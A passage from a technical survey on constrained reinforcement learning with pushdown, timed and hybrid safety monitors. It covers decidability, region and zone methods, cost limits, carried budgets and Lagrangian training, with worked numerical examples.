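This is a weighted average of acceptance probabilities. If every word had P(w) < λ, the average would also be below λ, and the violation probability would exceed 1 − λ. So some word must have P(w) ≥ λ.

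An algorithm that could tell whether a suitable policy exists would therefore solve the undecidable problem about words. So no algorithm can determine, for every finite environment and pushdown monitor, whether a policy that always finishes can meet a given limit on the probability of a violation.

With two letters, the task needs only the monitor for nested hazard zones with an extra check at the end. Writing a letter corresponds to entering a zone, and repeating it to leaving one. This monitor is deterministic and visibly pushdown, the properties that made implication decidable, but they do not help here. With the 46-state automaton, the environment needs only 48 states: one for writing, 46 for repeating and one for the end.

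Etessami and Yannakakis use the same idea without the second phase. In their construction, the agent writes each letter by calling a component. When the agent stops writing, the calls return one after another, and each return moves the probabilistic automaton according to that call's letter. The exits carry the automaton's state from one return to the next, so there are as many exits as states. The probability of success is the same weighted average. Because the stack in this construction also rises once and then falls once, the problem is undecidable even with that restriction.

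### Even a rough answer can be out of reach

Accepting an approximate answer does not make the problem decidable. Etessami and Yannakakis prove that, for any ε between 0 and 1/2, no algorithm can distinguish processes in which the agent can finish at a given exit with probability at least 1 − ε from those in which its best probability is at most ε. If that exit means "finished without a violation" and ε is small, no algorithm can determine whether the agent can almost certainly finish safely or almost certainly cannot, even when one of the two is guaranteed to be true.

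The undecidability proof rests on earlier work in which a probabilistic automaton checks whether its input lists every step of a two-counter machine's computation correctly, with the whole list repeated many times. If the machine halts, the agent can write out the computation often enough to be accepted with high probability, but if it never halts, every input has a low probability of acceptance. An algorithm that could distinguish the two cases would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

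They then widen the gap so that the better case has a value of exactly 1. Let p be the probability that an attempt succeeds. After a failure, the process makes two new attempts, and both have to succeed eventually. The overall probability x is the smallest non-negative solution of

x = p + (1 − p)x².

If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the overall probability of success is 1 when p is above 1/2 and p/(1 − p) when p is below 1/2. For example, p = 0.95 gives 1, and p = 0.05 gives about 0.053. No algorithm can always distinguish a process in which some policy succeeds with probability 1 from one in which every policy succeeds with probability at most ε.

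If some policy finishes safely with a probability above the threshold, a program that uses Esparza and colleagues' method to test policies of increasing depth will eventually find one. If no such policy exists, the search may never end. A failed search or training run therefore does not prove that no such policy exists.

An optimal policy may not exist. In the door example, each additional try lowers the violation probability, but an agent that keeps adding tries forever never gets through the door. Etessami and Yannakakis give a similar example with two exits. A policy that goes n calls deep succeeds with probability 1 − 1/2^n, while any deterministic policy that ignores the stack succeeds with probability 0.

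Minimising the probability of a violation is a different problem if the agent is allowed never to finish, because it can then write forever and never violate anything. Etessami and Yannakakis remove this loophole by stopping the process with probability 1/2 before each of the agent's choices. A stopped process counts as a violation with probability r, so an agent that writes forever has a violation probability of exactly r. An agent that writes a word w of length |w| has a violation probability of

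r(1 − 1/2^(|w|+1)) + (1 − P(w))/2^(|w|+1).

This is below r exactly when P(w) > 1 − r. With r = 0.1, four tries at the door give about 0.0994, while three give about 0.1008. No algorithm can determine in general whether the agent can get below r. But the early stops bring the results for long words extremely close to r, so the minimum in this construction is easy to approximate. The proof therefore leaves open whether the minimum can be approximated in general.

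### What discounting rescues

Discounting has a similar effect to stopping early, since a discount factor γ is equivalent to ending the process with probability 1 − γ at every step. Hahn and colleagues prove that, with discounting, the optimal value can be approximated, but whether it exceeds a given threshold is undecidable. Their results concern rewards but also apply to costs, because minimising a cost is the same as maximising its negative.

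The proof for exact thresholds uses a probabilistic automaton that stops with a fixed probability at each letter. Whether such an automaton accepts some word with probability at least 1/2 is still undecidable, so no algorithm can always determine whether some policy has a discounted return above a given number.

For approximation, an algorithm can ignore everything after a certain step. Suppose a violation has a one-off cost of 1. From step n onwards (counting from 0), it can add at most γ^n to the discounted cost. To get within ε of the true value, n therefore has to satisfy

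γ^n ≤ ε, so n ≥ ln ε / ln γ.

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this gives n ≥ 458.2, so 459 steps suffice. If the monitor resets and can assign a cost of 1 at every step, the later costs can total γ^n/(1 − γ), so 917 steps are needed.

Let v_n be the lowest discounted cost that any policy can achieve over the first n steps. For the one-off cost, the lowest cost over the whole trajectory lies between v_n and v_n + γ^n. If the limit is d = 0.1, some policy meets it when v_459 is 0.08, and none does when v_459 is 0.12. If v_459 is 0.095, the algorithm has to look further ahead, and 918 steps narrow the interval to less than 0.0001. But if the true minimum is exactly 0.1, the interval contains the limit for every n, so looking further ahead never settles the question. This is how an exact threshold question can remain undecidable even when the minimum can be computed to any desired precision.

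The calculation can still be far too large to carry out, because a monitor with two stack symbols can reach about 3 × 10^138 different stacks in 459 steps. A counter can reach only 460 values in that time, so its product with a robot on 400 cells has 184,000 states. A fixed maximum episode length makes the product finite in the same way, and it also makes exact thresholds decidable without discounting.

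Hahn and colleagues extend the approximation result to undiscounted rewards under stricter conditions. Every policy must finish within a bounded expected time, even if the transition probabilities are slightly wrong, and the expected stack height must fall as the process runs. The designer must also know how fast the expected height falls and how large the expected total reward can be.

If the transition probabilities are unknown, the designer has to estimate them first. Hahn and colleagues show that if the estimation errors over all states and actions add up to δ, and no single reward or cost exceeds 1, the discounted value changes by at most δ/(1 − γ)². To guarantee that this value is off by at most 0.01 when γ = 0.99, the estimation errors must add up to no more than one in a million.

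## What can be decided before training: timed and hybrid monitors

The motor-heat monitor takes only a few lines of code because it follows one trajectory at a time, and the length of each interval has already been measured. Checking before training whether any trajectory can take the monitor to its violating mode is a reachability problem, which covers every possible timing as well as every order of events. A motor can run for 3 seconds, 3.1 seconds or anything in between, so even one switch gives infinitely many cases. An algorithm can sort these cases into finitely many groups for some kinds of variable, but reachability is undecidable for others.

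As with pushdown monitors, most of these results come from verification and apply to constraints when the target is a violating mode.

### Regions

For timed automata, Alur and Dill group clock readings into "regions". Two sets of readings belong to the same region if they meet three conditions:

- Each clock has the same whole-number part in both, or is above the largest constant that the automaton compares it with in both.
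- The same clocks show exact whole numbers.
- The fractional parts of the clocks are in the same order.

The last two conditions ignore clocks that have passed their largest constant. Guards compare clocks with whole numbers, so all readings in a region satisfy the same guards. The order of the fractional parts determines which clock reaches its next whole number first. For example, x reaches 1 before y does if the automaton waits from x = 0.7 and y = 0.3, but not if it waits from x = 0.3 and y = 0.7.

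With two clocks, the regions can be drawn on a plane. Suppose x is on the horizontal axis with a largest constant of 2, and y is on the vertical axis with a largest constant of 1. Lines at the whole numbers up to these constants divide the plane into squares and strips, and a diagonal cuts each unit square into two triangles.

| Kind of region | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corner points | 6 | x = 0, y = 1 |
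| Line segments without their ends | 14 | 0 < x = y < 1 |
| Open areas | 8 | 0 < x < y < 1 |

As time passes, the current reading moves diagonally up and to the right. From the triangle 0 < x < y < 1, it always crosses the line y = 1 next. A reset moves it to one of the axes. An algorithm can therefore replace the infinitely many readings with 28 regions and run an ordinary graph search.

For n clocks with largest constants c_1, …, c_n, Alur and Dill show that the number of regions is at most

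n! · 2^n · (2c_1 + 2) · … · (2c_n + 2).

For three clocks with a largest constant of 100, the upper bound on the number of regions is 3! · 2³ · 202³, or about 4 × 10^8. The exact count is about 26 million, which still gives a robot on a grid of 400 cells about 10 billion combinations of cell and region.

A search can explore a path through the 26 million regions while storing little more than its current region, which takes 25 bits. Alur and Dill use this idea in proving that reachability for timed automata is PSPACE-complete. The worst case is no easier when time takes only whole-number values. However, if the whole composition has only one clock, reachability is no harder than in an ordinary graph.

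Regions can also be used to decide whether one deterministic timed monitor's constraint implies another's. Any two timed monitors can be combined into one timed automaton, and the search is the same kind as for visibly pushdown monitors. This requires determinism, because Alur and Dill prove that no algorithm can decide whether a nondeterministic timed automaton accepts every timed sequence.

Roy and colleagues use regions for learning with timed rewards. Their finite product pairs each region with one of its corner points. For example, the region that contains x = 1.2 and y = 0.5 has corners at (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1). If the discount factor is close enough to 1, the return is almost a linear function of the waiting times, so the best waits lie close to corners. This calls for caution with constraints, because a policy that acts at a corner may act just before a deadline, where a small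 unexpected delay causes a violation.

### Zones

*Model Checking Real-Time Systems* notes that regions are too fine-grained for practical use. Most tools use zones, which are sets of clock readings defined by limits on individual clocks and on the differences between them. The zone in which x and y both lie between 0 and 100 covers 60,401 regions.

Suppose an alarm starts clock y. The robot enters a room 2 to 4 seconds later, which starts clock x, and stays inside for 5 to 6 seconds. The constraint requires it to be out within 10 seconds of the alarm. A zone-based tool would reason as follows:

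1. At the entry, x = 0 and 2 ≤ y ≤ 4.
2. Both clocks then run at the same rate, so 2 ≤ y − x ≤ 4.
3. At the exit, x ≤ 6, so y ≤ 6 + 4 = 10.

Three steps cover every possible timing and show that the robot always meets the deadline. If it could enter 5 seconds after the alarm, y could reach 11 and the tool would find a violation.

*Zone-based verification of timed automata* (Bouyer, Gastin and colleagues, 2022) explains how tools store and combine zones. They store the limits for n clocks in a table with (n + 1)² entries and use a shortest-path algorithm to find limits that follow from others, such as y ≤ 10 above. The time for each operation grows at most with the cube of the number of clocks.

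The search can still produce new zones forever. If a loop resets x every second but never resets y, the difference y − x keeps growing. UPPAAL relaxes limits that exceed the largest relevant constant. TChecker, a newer open-source tool, keeps the zones exact but skips a new zone if an earlier one allows all the same future behaviour. The choice of method matters when guards compare two clocks. Bouyer and colleagues describe an automaton for which any method that relaxes limits to get a finite set of zones reports a violation that cannot happen.

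In their experience, these techniques usually leave only a few zones per control state, so the main obstacle is the number of control states rather than the hundreds of millions of regions. Each control state here combines an environment state with a monitor state. They mention robotics models with only three clocks whose larger versions had too many control states to analyze. A large environment can thus be a bigger problem than a few extra clocks in the monitor. Zone methods also work for pushdown timed automata, so a monitor can have both a stack and clocks.

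### Rates other than 1

Henzinger and colleagues extend the PSPACE result to initialised rectangular automata, which reset a variable whenever its rate interval changes. They translate an automaton with n variables into a timed automaton with 2n + 1 clocks.

The translation first replaces each variable with its lowest and highest possible values, each of which has an exact rate in every mode, as in the water-tank example. The translation then rescales these values into clocks. If a variable rises at 3 per second, a value of 6 becomes a clock reading of 2, and the guard "at least 12" becomes "at least 4". A variable with rate 0 holds one of finitely many constants, which the finite state can store. The one additional clock helps with strict and infinite limits.

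The resets matter because a timed automaton cannot rescale a clock. Suppose the rate changes from 3 to 2 while the variable is at 6. The clock reads 6/3 = 2 but should now read 6/2 = 3. A timed automaton can set a clock to a constant, but it cannot multiply an arbitrary reading by 1.5. If the switch resets the variable to a constant, the correct clock reading is also a constant, so the automaton can set it.

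### Why one stopwatch is too much

Henzinger and colleagues prove that without these resets, reachability is undecidable for timed automata with even one additional variable that alternates between any two different rates. The simplest such variable is a stopwatch, with rates 1 and 0, which the monitor for total time in a contaminated room needs. Motor heat has rates 1 and −0.5, plus 0 when the motor is cold. A timed automaton with either variable added is no longer in the decidable class.

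The proof builds an automaton that simulates a two-counter machine and reaches a target mode exactly when the machine halts. With the motor's rates, a clock reading of (1/2)^u represents the count u, so readings of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 represent counts of 0, 1 and 2. Doubling the reading therefore subtracts one from the count.

Suppose clock c reads 0.25. The automaton works in rounds of 4 seconds, and every clock returns to 0 when it reaches 4. It subtracts one with the help of the two-rate variable z:

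1. It sets z to 0 at the moment when c returns to 0, and lets z rise at rate 1 until the round ends. Both then read 0.25.
2. It resets c to 0 and lets z fall by 0.5 per second.
3. When z reaches 0, half a second has passed, so c reads 0.5.

To add one, the automaton uses the rates in the opposite order. z first falls to −0.125, then takes 0.125 seconds to rise back to 0, so c ends at 0.125. The automaton tests whether the count is zero with a guard that checks whether c is 1. Other clocks mark the rounds and store the second count, for a total of five clocks. Reachability is therefore as hard as the halting problem.

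The automaton stores larger counts as smaller fractions, so the count can grow without limit even though every variable stays within a small range. Setting a maximum temperature therefore does not make this monitor finite, although setting a maximum charge did so for the battery monitor.

The theorem shows that no general method is guaranteed to finish with the right answer for every automaton in the class, but a designer can still check a particular motor on a simple schedule with ordinary arithmetic. The proof also depends on storing arbitrarily small fractions exactly, which no real motor does, so a simpler model may be enough.

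### Ways back to a decidable problem

One option is to reset the heat at every change of mode by rounding it up to the next whole number. For example, one switch applies when 5 < h ≤ 6 and sets h to 6. The automaton is then initialised, and it never misses a violation. Resetting the heat to 0 instead would erase the history the monitor is meant to record.

But the rounding errors can build up. If the motor repeatedly runs for 0.1 seconds and rests for 0.2, its true heat returns to 0 each time, but the rounded estimate gains 1 per cycle and triggers a false alarm after 3 seconds.

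A designer can also restrict when the mode may change. *Discrete-time control for rectangular hybrid automata* proves that if switches happen only at whole-numbered times, rectangular automata have finitely many groups of equivalent configurations, even without resets. With one-second steps, for example, the motor's heat is always a multiple of 0.5 between 0 and 10 until a violation occurs, so it has 21 possible values. Steps of a tenth of a second give 201. Between steps the heat moves in only one direction, so its peak always falls on a step.

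This model includes every real trajectory if only the agent switches the motor and the agent acts at fixed intervals. If a person or a thermostat can switch the motor at any moment, the model leaves out some real trajectories, so a search may miss a violation.

Limiting the length of episodes makes reachability decidable for some hybrid automata. *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (Brihaye, Doyen and colleagues, 2011) proves this for rectangular automata whose rates are never negative. The time limit alone doesn't bound the number of switches, because in continuous time an automaton can switch any number of times within one second. The proof first simplifies the automaton so that every exact test checks whether a variable equals 1 and then resets it to 0. If the highest rate is r, a variable needs at least 1/r seconds between two such tests, so n variables allow at most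 nrT of them in T seconds. Between these tests, a shorter trajectory can replace any very long one and still end in the same place, which leaves finitely many paths to check.

The calculation can still be very large. For a simplified automaton with two variables, four modes and eight switches, the upper limit in the proof is about 10,000 steps in each short stretch of time. *Time-bounded Reachability for Hybrid Automata* (2012) shows that the problem is NEXPTIME-complete, so even a nondeterministic algorithm, which can guess, needs more than polynomial time in the worst case.

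| Monitor and environment together | Reachability without a time limit | With a time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Timed automaton | PSPACE-complete | Decidable |
| Initialised rectangular automaton | PSPACE-complete | Decidable |
| Rectangular automaton with no negative rates, such as a stopwatch | Undecidable | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Rectangular automaton with positive and negative rates, such as motor heat | Undecidable | Undecidable |

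A time limit thus makes the problem decidable for monitors like the contaminated-room one, but not for monitors like the motor-heat one. Replacing the heat with two variables that only rise, one for heating and one for cooling, does not help, because the monitor would have to compare their difference with 10. Brihaye and colleagues prove that guards on differences also make the time-bounded problem undecidable.

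Limiting the number of switches works for motor heat because each path through the modes then gives a finite set of linear inequalities. However, the number of paths can double with every switch.

The last option is to over-approximate, which means computing a set that contains every reachable configuration and possibly others. An exact search repeatedly adds the configurations reachable in one more step. Henzinger and colleagues point out that this search eventually finds any reachable violation but may run forever if there is none. A tool can make the search stop by rounding its sets outwards. It can also simplify the dynamics. For example, a motor that loses 10% of its heat per second cools at between 0.5 and 1 per second while its heat is between 5 and 10, so a rectangular automaton can represent it by allowing any cooling rate from 0.5 to 1.

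If the larger set contains no violation, the system is safe, but if it contains one, the system may still be safe. Suppose a controller runs the motor for at most 6 seconds at a time and then rests it for at least 12. If the motor heats by exactly 1 per second and cools by exactly 0.5, the heat never exceeds 6. But if the designer only knows that it heats by 0.9 to 1.1 per second and cools by 0.4 to 0.6, the highest possible heat after the first three runs is 6.6, 8.4 and 10.2, so the check fails even if the real motor is safe. The designer can measure the rates more precisely or extend the rest to 16.5 seconds, which is long enough for the highest estimate to return to 0 after every run.

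### Games and chance

Deciding whether the agent can always avoid a violation means solving a timed game, in which an opponent controls the environment's events and their timing. For timed automata, regions turn this into a finite game solvable in exponential time. UPPAAL has an extension for such games. Bouyer and colleagues list as an open question whether the newer zone methods used in TChecker can be adapted to these games.

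Timed games need a rule that prevents the agent from avoiding a violation by fitting infinitely many actions into a finite time. If a violation is due after 10 seconds, the agent could act after 5 seconds, then after another 2.5, then 1.25, and so on, without ever reaching the tenth second. No program can do this, and sampled safety games exclude it by fixing the time between actions.

Chance causes fewer problems with clocks than with a stack. In a probabilistic timed automaton, a switch can lead to several outcomes with fixed probabilities. Sproston (2019), in *Verification and Control for Probabilistic Hybrid Automata with Finite Bisimulations*, carries results about automata without chance over to probabilistic ones by treating each probability distribution as a label on a switch. If the configurations of the labelled automaton form finitely many equivalent groups, the same groups work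 for the probabilistic one. The regions of a timed automaton are groups of this kind.

The product is then a finite Markov decision process, so standard algorithms can find the lowest violation probability that any policy achieves. Unlike with a pushdown monitor, it is decidable whether some policy can keep that probability within a given limit. This problem is EXPTIME-complete in both continuous and discrete time.

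Sproston's example is a thermostat. When the temperature falls to between 10 and 12 degrees, the heater comes on, with a 0.1 probability that the temperature sensor is faulty. The temperature keeps its value when its rate changes, so it poses the same difficulty as motor heat. Sproston proves that verification and control are decidable for such systems if switches happen only at whole-number times.

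In continuous time, resets help less once chance is involved. An initialised rectangular automaton can be translated exactly into clocks, but the translation is only approximate if the automaton is probabilistic. The clocks store only the lowest and highest possible values, so the exact value can depend on what happens later. Suppose a tank's level is between 30 and 40 cm when a fair coin decides the rule. On heads, any level below 33 cm is a violation, and on tails, any level above 37 cm is. No level violates both rules, so the probability of a violation is at most 1/2. The translated automaton gives a probability of 1 because its interval contains violating levels for either result.

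Stochastic hybrid systems draw values or times from continuous distributions. Regions no longer work, because clock readings of 0.2 and 0.9 belong to the same region but leave different amounts of time for a random event to happen before the clock reaches 1. The methods that Sproston surveys for these systems approximate them with probabilistic hybrid automata. One way is to divide the possible values into intervals, keep the probability of each interval and let an opponent choose the exact value within it.

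Suppose a cold motor starts a run whose length is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12 seconds. The probability that its heat exceeds 10 is 1/6, or about 0.17. With four intervals, the opponent can cause a violation whenever the length falls between 9 and 12 seconds, which gives an upper bound of 0.25. Sixteen intervals lower the bound to about 0.19. If the limit is 0.2, sixteen intervals are enough to prove that the motor meets it, but four are not.

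## Adding the monitor to a constrained decision process

Pre-training checks search the product of the environment and the monitor for violations. Training uses the same product and adds rewards, costs and a limit. The designer also has to decide what happens after a violation and exactly what the limit bounds.

### The product, step by step

A state of the product is a pair (s, m), where s is the environment's state and m is the monitor's configuration. When the agent takes action a, the environment moves to s′. The monitor then reads the event f(s, a, s′), moves to m′ and completes any silent moves. The agent receives its reward, and a cost of 1 if m′ is violating and m was not.

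The monitor is deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the environment. The product moves from (s, m) to (s′, m′) with probability P(s′ | s, a) if m′ = δ(m, f(s, a, s′)), and with probability 0 otherwise.

For a pushdown monitor, suppose the robot in the nested hazard zones has the stack BA⊥ and tries to leave B. It takes the wrong door 2% of the time, and the translation function reports this as an exit from the other kind of zone:

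| Outcome | Probability | Event | Next configuration | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right door | 0.98 | exit B | (ok, A⊥) | 0 |
| Wrong door | 0.02 | exit A | (violation, BA⊥) | 1 |

For a hybrid monitor, each event comes with a duration τ. The monitor first lets its variables change for τ seconds, making any silent switches due in that time, and then reads the event. If steps differ in length, the discount for a step should be γ^τ. Otherwise an agent could change the weight of a later cost by acting more or less often.

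### After a violation

The simplest response to a violation is to end the episode. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) does this and assigns the violation a cost of 1. The expected cost is then the discounted probability of a violation, which makes the limit easier to choose. But ending the episode also ends the rewards. If a robot receives a reward of −1 per step until it finishes its task, a violation that ends the episode 100 steps early raises its total reward by 100. The robot then has an incentive to use all the probability of violation that the limit allows.

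The designer can instead let the environment continue while the monitor stays in its violating state. Varricchione and colleagues treat the machine's final states this way in the product they define for rewards. Because the agent is penalized only once per episode, it has no reason to respect the constraint after the first violation.

The monitor has to keep adding to the constraint cost after the first violation so that the agent still has a reason to avoid further ones. It can reset and count each new violation, but resetting the stack loses track of the zones that are still open. It can also add 1 for every step spent in violation. The total then measures how long violations last, so one violation of 50 steps counts as much as 50 violations of one step.

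### What a cost limit can mean

These choices affect which policy is best. Suppose a robot may go down once through nested zones, to any depth up to 10, and must then come back out. It earns 1 for each zone it enters. Each exit fails independently with probability 0.02, and a failed exit is a violation. The limit is 0.05.

If the robot turns round at depth k, the probability of at least one failed exit is 1 − 0.98^k. This is 0.0396 at depth 2, 0.0588 at depth 3 and 0.183 at depth 10. The table gives the best expected reward under four interpretations of the limit. In the third row, each entry or exit takes one step and the discount applies only to the cost.

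| Limit | Best reward with at most 10 zones | Best reward with no maximum depth |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failed exits at most 0.05 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Probability of any failed exit at most 0.05 | 2.73 | No optimum |
| Discounted cost of the first failed exit at most 0.05, with γ = 0.99 | 3.16 | No optimum |
| No failed exit on any trajectory | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the robot continues after a failed exit and incurs a cost for each failure. Every zone adds 0.02 to the expected cost, so the average depth can be at most 2.5, no matter how the robot distributes its visits.

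The second row needs a monitor that assigns a cost only to the first violation. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a limit on the probability of a violation is not equivalent to a limit on expected cumulative cost. This is true when the cost depends only on the current step of the environment. In the product, a permanent verdict records whether a violation has already occurred, so the two limits are equivalent if the cost is undiscounted.

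Without that bit, a designer can use the stricter limit on the expected number of violations. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) also turns limits on probability into limits on cumulative cost, which it tightens by adding slack. With enough slack, the policy stays safe with the required probability up to a chosen time.

The third row shows how discounting weakens the limit. The best policy goes to depth 10 in about 32% of episodes, which gives a real violation probability of 0.058. With no maximum depth, the robot can go down 259 zones every time. By the time it starts to leave, the discount has reduced the cost of a failure to about 0.07. The expected cost is therefore just under 0.05, even though the robot has a 99.5% chance of a failed exit.

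### Two lessons from the second row

A cautious robot would use its allowance of 0.05 by mixing depths 2 and 3. If it goes to depth 3 in 54% of episodes and depth 2 in the rest, its violation probability is 0.05 and it earns 2.54. But it earns 2.73 if it goes to depth 10 in 27.3% of episodes and stays out in the rest.

A linear program, which maximises a linear function under linear constraints, explains the difference. Let x_k be the probability that the robot reaches depth k. The problem is to

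maximise x_1 + x_2 + … + x_10
subject to 0.02 (x_1 + 0.98 x_2 + … + 0.98⁹ x_10) ≤ 0.05 and 1 ≥ x_1 ≥ x_2 ≥ … ≥ x_10 ≥ 0.

The first zone adds 0.02 to the violation probability, but the tenth adds only about 0.017, because a failure there changes the outcome only if all the other exits succeed. Every zone gives the same reward, so deeper zones give more reward per unit of risk. The robot must pass through the shallower zones to reach the deeper ones, so the best solution makes all ten probabilities equal to 0.273.

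A limit on expected risk therefore allows the robot to take a known risk of 18% in about one episode in four, because the lower risk in the other episodes keeps the average within the limit. If the designer wants the risk to stay below 5% whenever the robot goes in, the maximum depth has to be 2, and the robot earns 2.

Without a maximum depth, no policy is optimal. A robot that goes to depth K with probability 0.05 violates the constraint in at most 5% of episodes, so it meets the limit for any K. It earns 0.05K on average, which is 5 for 100 zones and 50 for 1,000, so going deeper always earns more. Discounting only the reward does not solve this. With γ = 0.99, the best returns approach 5 as K grows, but no policy that always comes back out reaches 5.

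### Optimal policies when the product is finite

For a finite product with discounted rewards and costs, an optimal policy always exists if any policy meets the limits. It can be stationary, which means that its action probabilities depend only on the current state of the product. A linear program finds it. The unknown x(z, a) is the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in product state z. The constraints say that these visits must balance:

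Σ_a x(z′, a) = μ(z′) + γ Σ_{z,a} P(z′ | z, a) x(z, a),

where μ is the distribution of the initial state. The expected reward and cost are both linear in x, and the policy takes action a in state z with probability x(z, a) / Σ_b x(z, b).

Wagner and colleagues extend this approach to objectives and constraints that concern infinite behaviour, such as "visit the charger infinitely often". One finite automaton can express the objective and another the constraint, and the product combines both with the environment. Their linear program computes the probability that the agent eventually settles in each part of the product where it can stay forever. An optimal policy always exists, but it may have to be a random choice between two stationary policies.

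Suppose a robot can stay in a room or leave it for good. Its objective is to stay forever, but a constraint requires it to leave in at least 90% of runs. If a stationary policy has any chance of leaving at each step, the robot eventually leaves with probability 1. The best policy chooses randomly once at the start, staying forever in 10% of runs and leaving in the rest, so the robot has to remember the choice. Wagner and colleagues prove that a stationary policy is enough if the constraint must hold with probability 1.

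When the transition probabilities are unknown, the algorithm estimates them from experience and solves the linear program for the estimated model. The loss of performance and the excess violations shrink to zero as data accumulates. No algorithm can guarantee that a given amount of data will be enough, even for problems without a constraint.

The type of constraint also affects whether an optimal policy exists. *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints* (Zeitler, Miller and colleagues, 2024) combines a discounted reward with a constraint that must hold with probability 1. For a safety constraint, an optimal policy exists and needs neither randomness nor extra memory. For a constraint such as "eventually reach the charger", an optimal policy may not exist even in a finite environment, because a robot that earns rewards elsewhere can always gain by postponing the trip. An algorithm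 can still find a policy within any chosen distance of the best return in polynomial time.

### When the product is infinite

A stack or a real-valued variable makes the product infinite, and the standard facts then need conditions. Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2018), in *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces*, prove that a stationary randomised optimum still exists with discounting if some policy meets the limits and three further conditions hold:

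- The set of actions is compact, which is always true of a finite set.
- The transition probabilities vary continuously, and rewards and costs have no jumps in the wrong direction.
- Rewards do not grow too quickly as the process moves through its states.

One version of their theorem requires continuity only in the action. With finitely many actions and bounded rewards and costs, all three conditions therefore hold for both pushdown and hybrid monitors.

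Continuous actions need more care because a guard makes the monitor's next mode change abruptly at a threshold. Suppose the agent earns a reward for each second that it runs a motor, and a rule forbids reaching a heat of 10. The agent has no optimal choice, because it can always run the motor slightly longer and still stay below 10. A strict guard can cause the same problem in a timed reward machine.

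Even when an optimal policy exists, it may not be sensible. If the depth example has no maximum depth and discounts both reward and cost by 0.99, the theorem applies, but the optimal robot goes down forever, collects a total discounted reward of 100 and never risks an exit. The designer has to require the robot to return separately, which brings back the postponement problem that Zeitler and colleagues describe.

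Without discounting, the total cost may be infinite. *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery* (Piunovskiy and Zhang, 2023) studies processes with a zero-cost absorbing state, the "cemetery", which an agent may never reach. The aim is to minimise a non-negative cost subject to J limits on other non-negative costs. Under continuity conditions like those above, an optimal policy exists whenever some policy meets the limits. If policies that take infinite expected time to reach the cemetery are never optimal, the optimum can be achieved by a random choice among at most J + 1 deterministic stationary policies. With ten zones, the solution to the depth example has this form. It has one limit, so the random choice is between two policies, staying out and going to depth 10. With no maximum depth, the example falls outside the theorem because its objective is a reward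 that can grow without bound.

The linear program also still works in principle. *Discounted continuous-time constrained Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2012) shows, for continuous-time processes, that a solution of the program gives an optimal stationary policy and vice versa. But the program has infinitely many unknowns, so a computer can solve only a truncated version. With a stack, it can be undecidable whether any policy meets a given limit exactly.

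### Carrying the remaining budget

The constraint in the last row of the table requires every trajectory to stay within the limit. If the limit is zero violations, the monitor's violating state already provides the memory needed. If the limit allows some cost, the agent also needs to know how much of that allowance remains.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two actions. "Left" earns a reward and does one unit of damage, and "right" ends the episode. If the total damage may never exceed Δ, the best policy goes left Δ times and then right. A stationary policy without memory can't do this. If it has any chance of going left, it may do so more than Δ times, so it must always go right.

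The solution is to add the remaining budget to the state. In Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, the budget z starts at the limit d and changes at each step by the rule

z_{t+1} = (z_t − c_t) / γ.

While z is at or above zero, the discounted cost so far is within the limit. When z falls below zero, the method replaces the usual objective with a large penalty n at every step. This turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one that any reinforcement learning algorithm can address. If the penalty is infinite and some policy avoids it, the optimal policy satisfies the limit with probability 1.

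The budget is a monitor variable. For example, the time limit for the contaminated room is a budget of ten minutes that runs down only while the robot is inside. However, not every hybrid variable is a budget. Wachi and colleagues prove that checking the total cost at the end is equivalent to checking the remaining budget at each step, but their proof requires nonnegative costs. Motor heat can fall, so a final check could miss that the motor exceeded its limit earlier.

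When γ is below 1, the budget grows at every step where the agent incurs no cost. With γ = 0.99, for example, a budget of 0.1 exceeds 1 after 230 such steps, which permits a violation with a cost of 1. Sootla and colleagues used γ = 1 for the safety cost in all their experiments with this method, which prevents this growth.

Algorithms that carry the budget were compared with Lagrangian methods, which penalise the average cost. On a pendulum task with a budget of 30, three algorithms that carried the budget kept every test trajectory within it, while their Lagrangian counterparts exceeded it on some trajectories. In a harder navigation task, a few trajectories exceeded the budget even when the algorithm carried it, and the average reward was lower than with the Lagrangian method. A policy trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 also worked for budgets of 40 and 80.

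A real program needs a finite penalty n. On a double pendulum, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of trajectories that exceeded the budget, but values of 10,000 or more led to additional violations, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems. In the depth example with ten zones, a one-off penalty of 55 is enough to keep the robot out. No finite penalty is enough if there is no maximum depth, because the robot earns more than n by visiting more than n zones.

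Castellano and colleagues also compute the smallest budget with which each action is safe. This is the largest value, over all possible next states, of the immediate damage plus the smallest budget needed from that state. If the robot in the depth example continues after a failed exit, it needs a budget equal to the height of its stack, since every exit might fail. A limit of two failures per trajectory therefore allows a depth of at most 2. For a general pushdown monitor, the smallest safe budget depends on the whole stack, so a table with one number per environment state cannot represent it.

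Later work addresses two weaknesses of budgets. Sootla and colleagues left open how to prevent violations during training. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) reduces them by adjusting the initial budget as training proceeds, using either a standard feedback controller or a second learner. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) addresses the amount of computation required. If costs can take many different values, the number of possible budgets grows quickly, and finding even a roughly optimal policy that respects the budget at every step is NP-hard. The paper's algorithm rounds the accumulated cost down to a smaller set of values. It runs in polynomial time if no single cost is too large. It loses no reward, but it may exceed the budget B by up to a chosen amount ε. A designer who can't accept any excess can set the budget to B − ε and give up some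 reward.

### Lagrangian training

Most algorithms for constrained decision processes convert an expected limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier. The agent maximises

J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d),

which amounts to training on the reward r − λc. Meanwhile, the algorithm measures the average cost and updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_c − d)),

where η is a step size. The penalty rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. Quint and colleagues trained simulated robots this way with a limit of 25 on the expected cost per episode.

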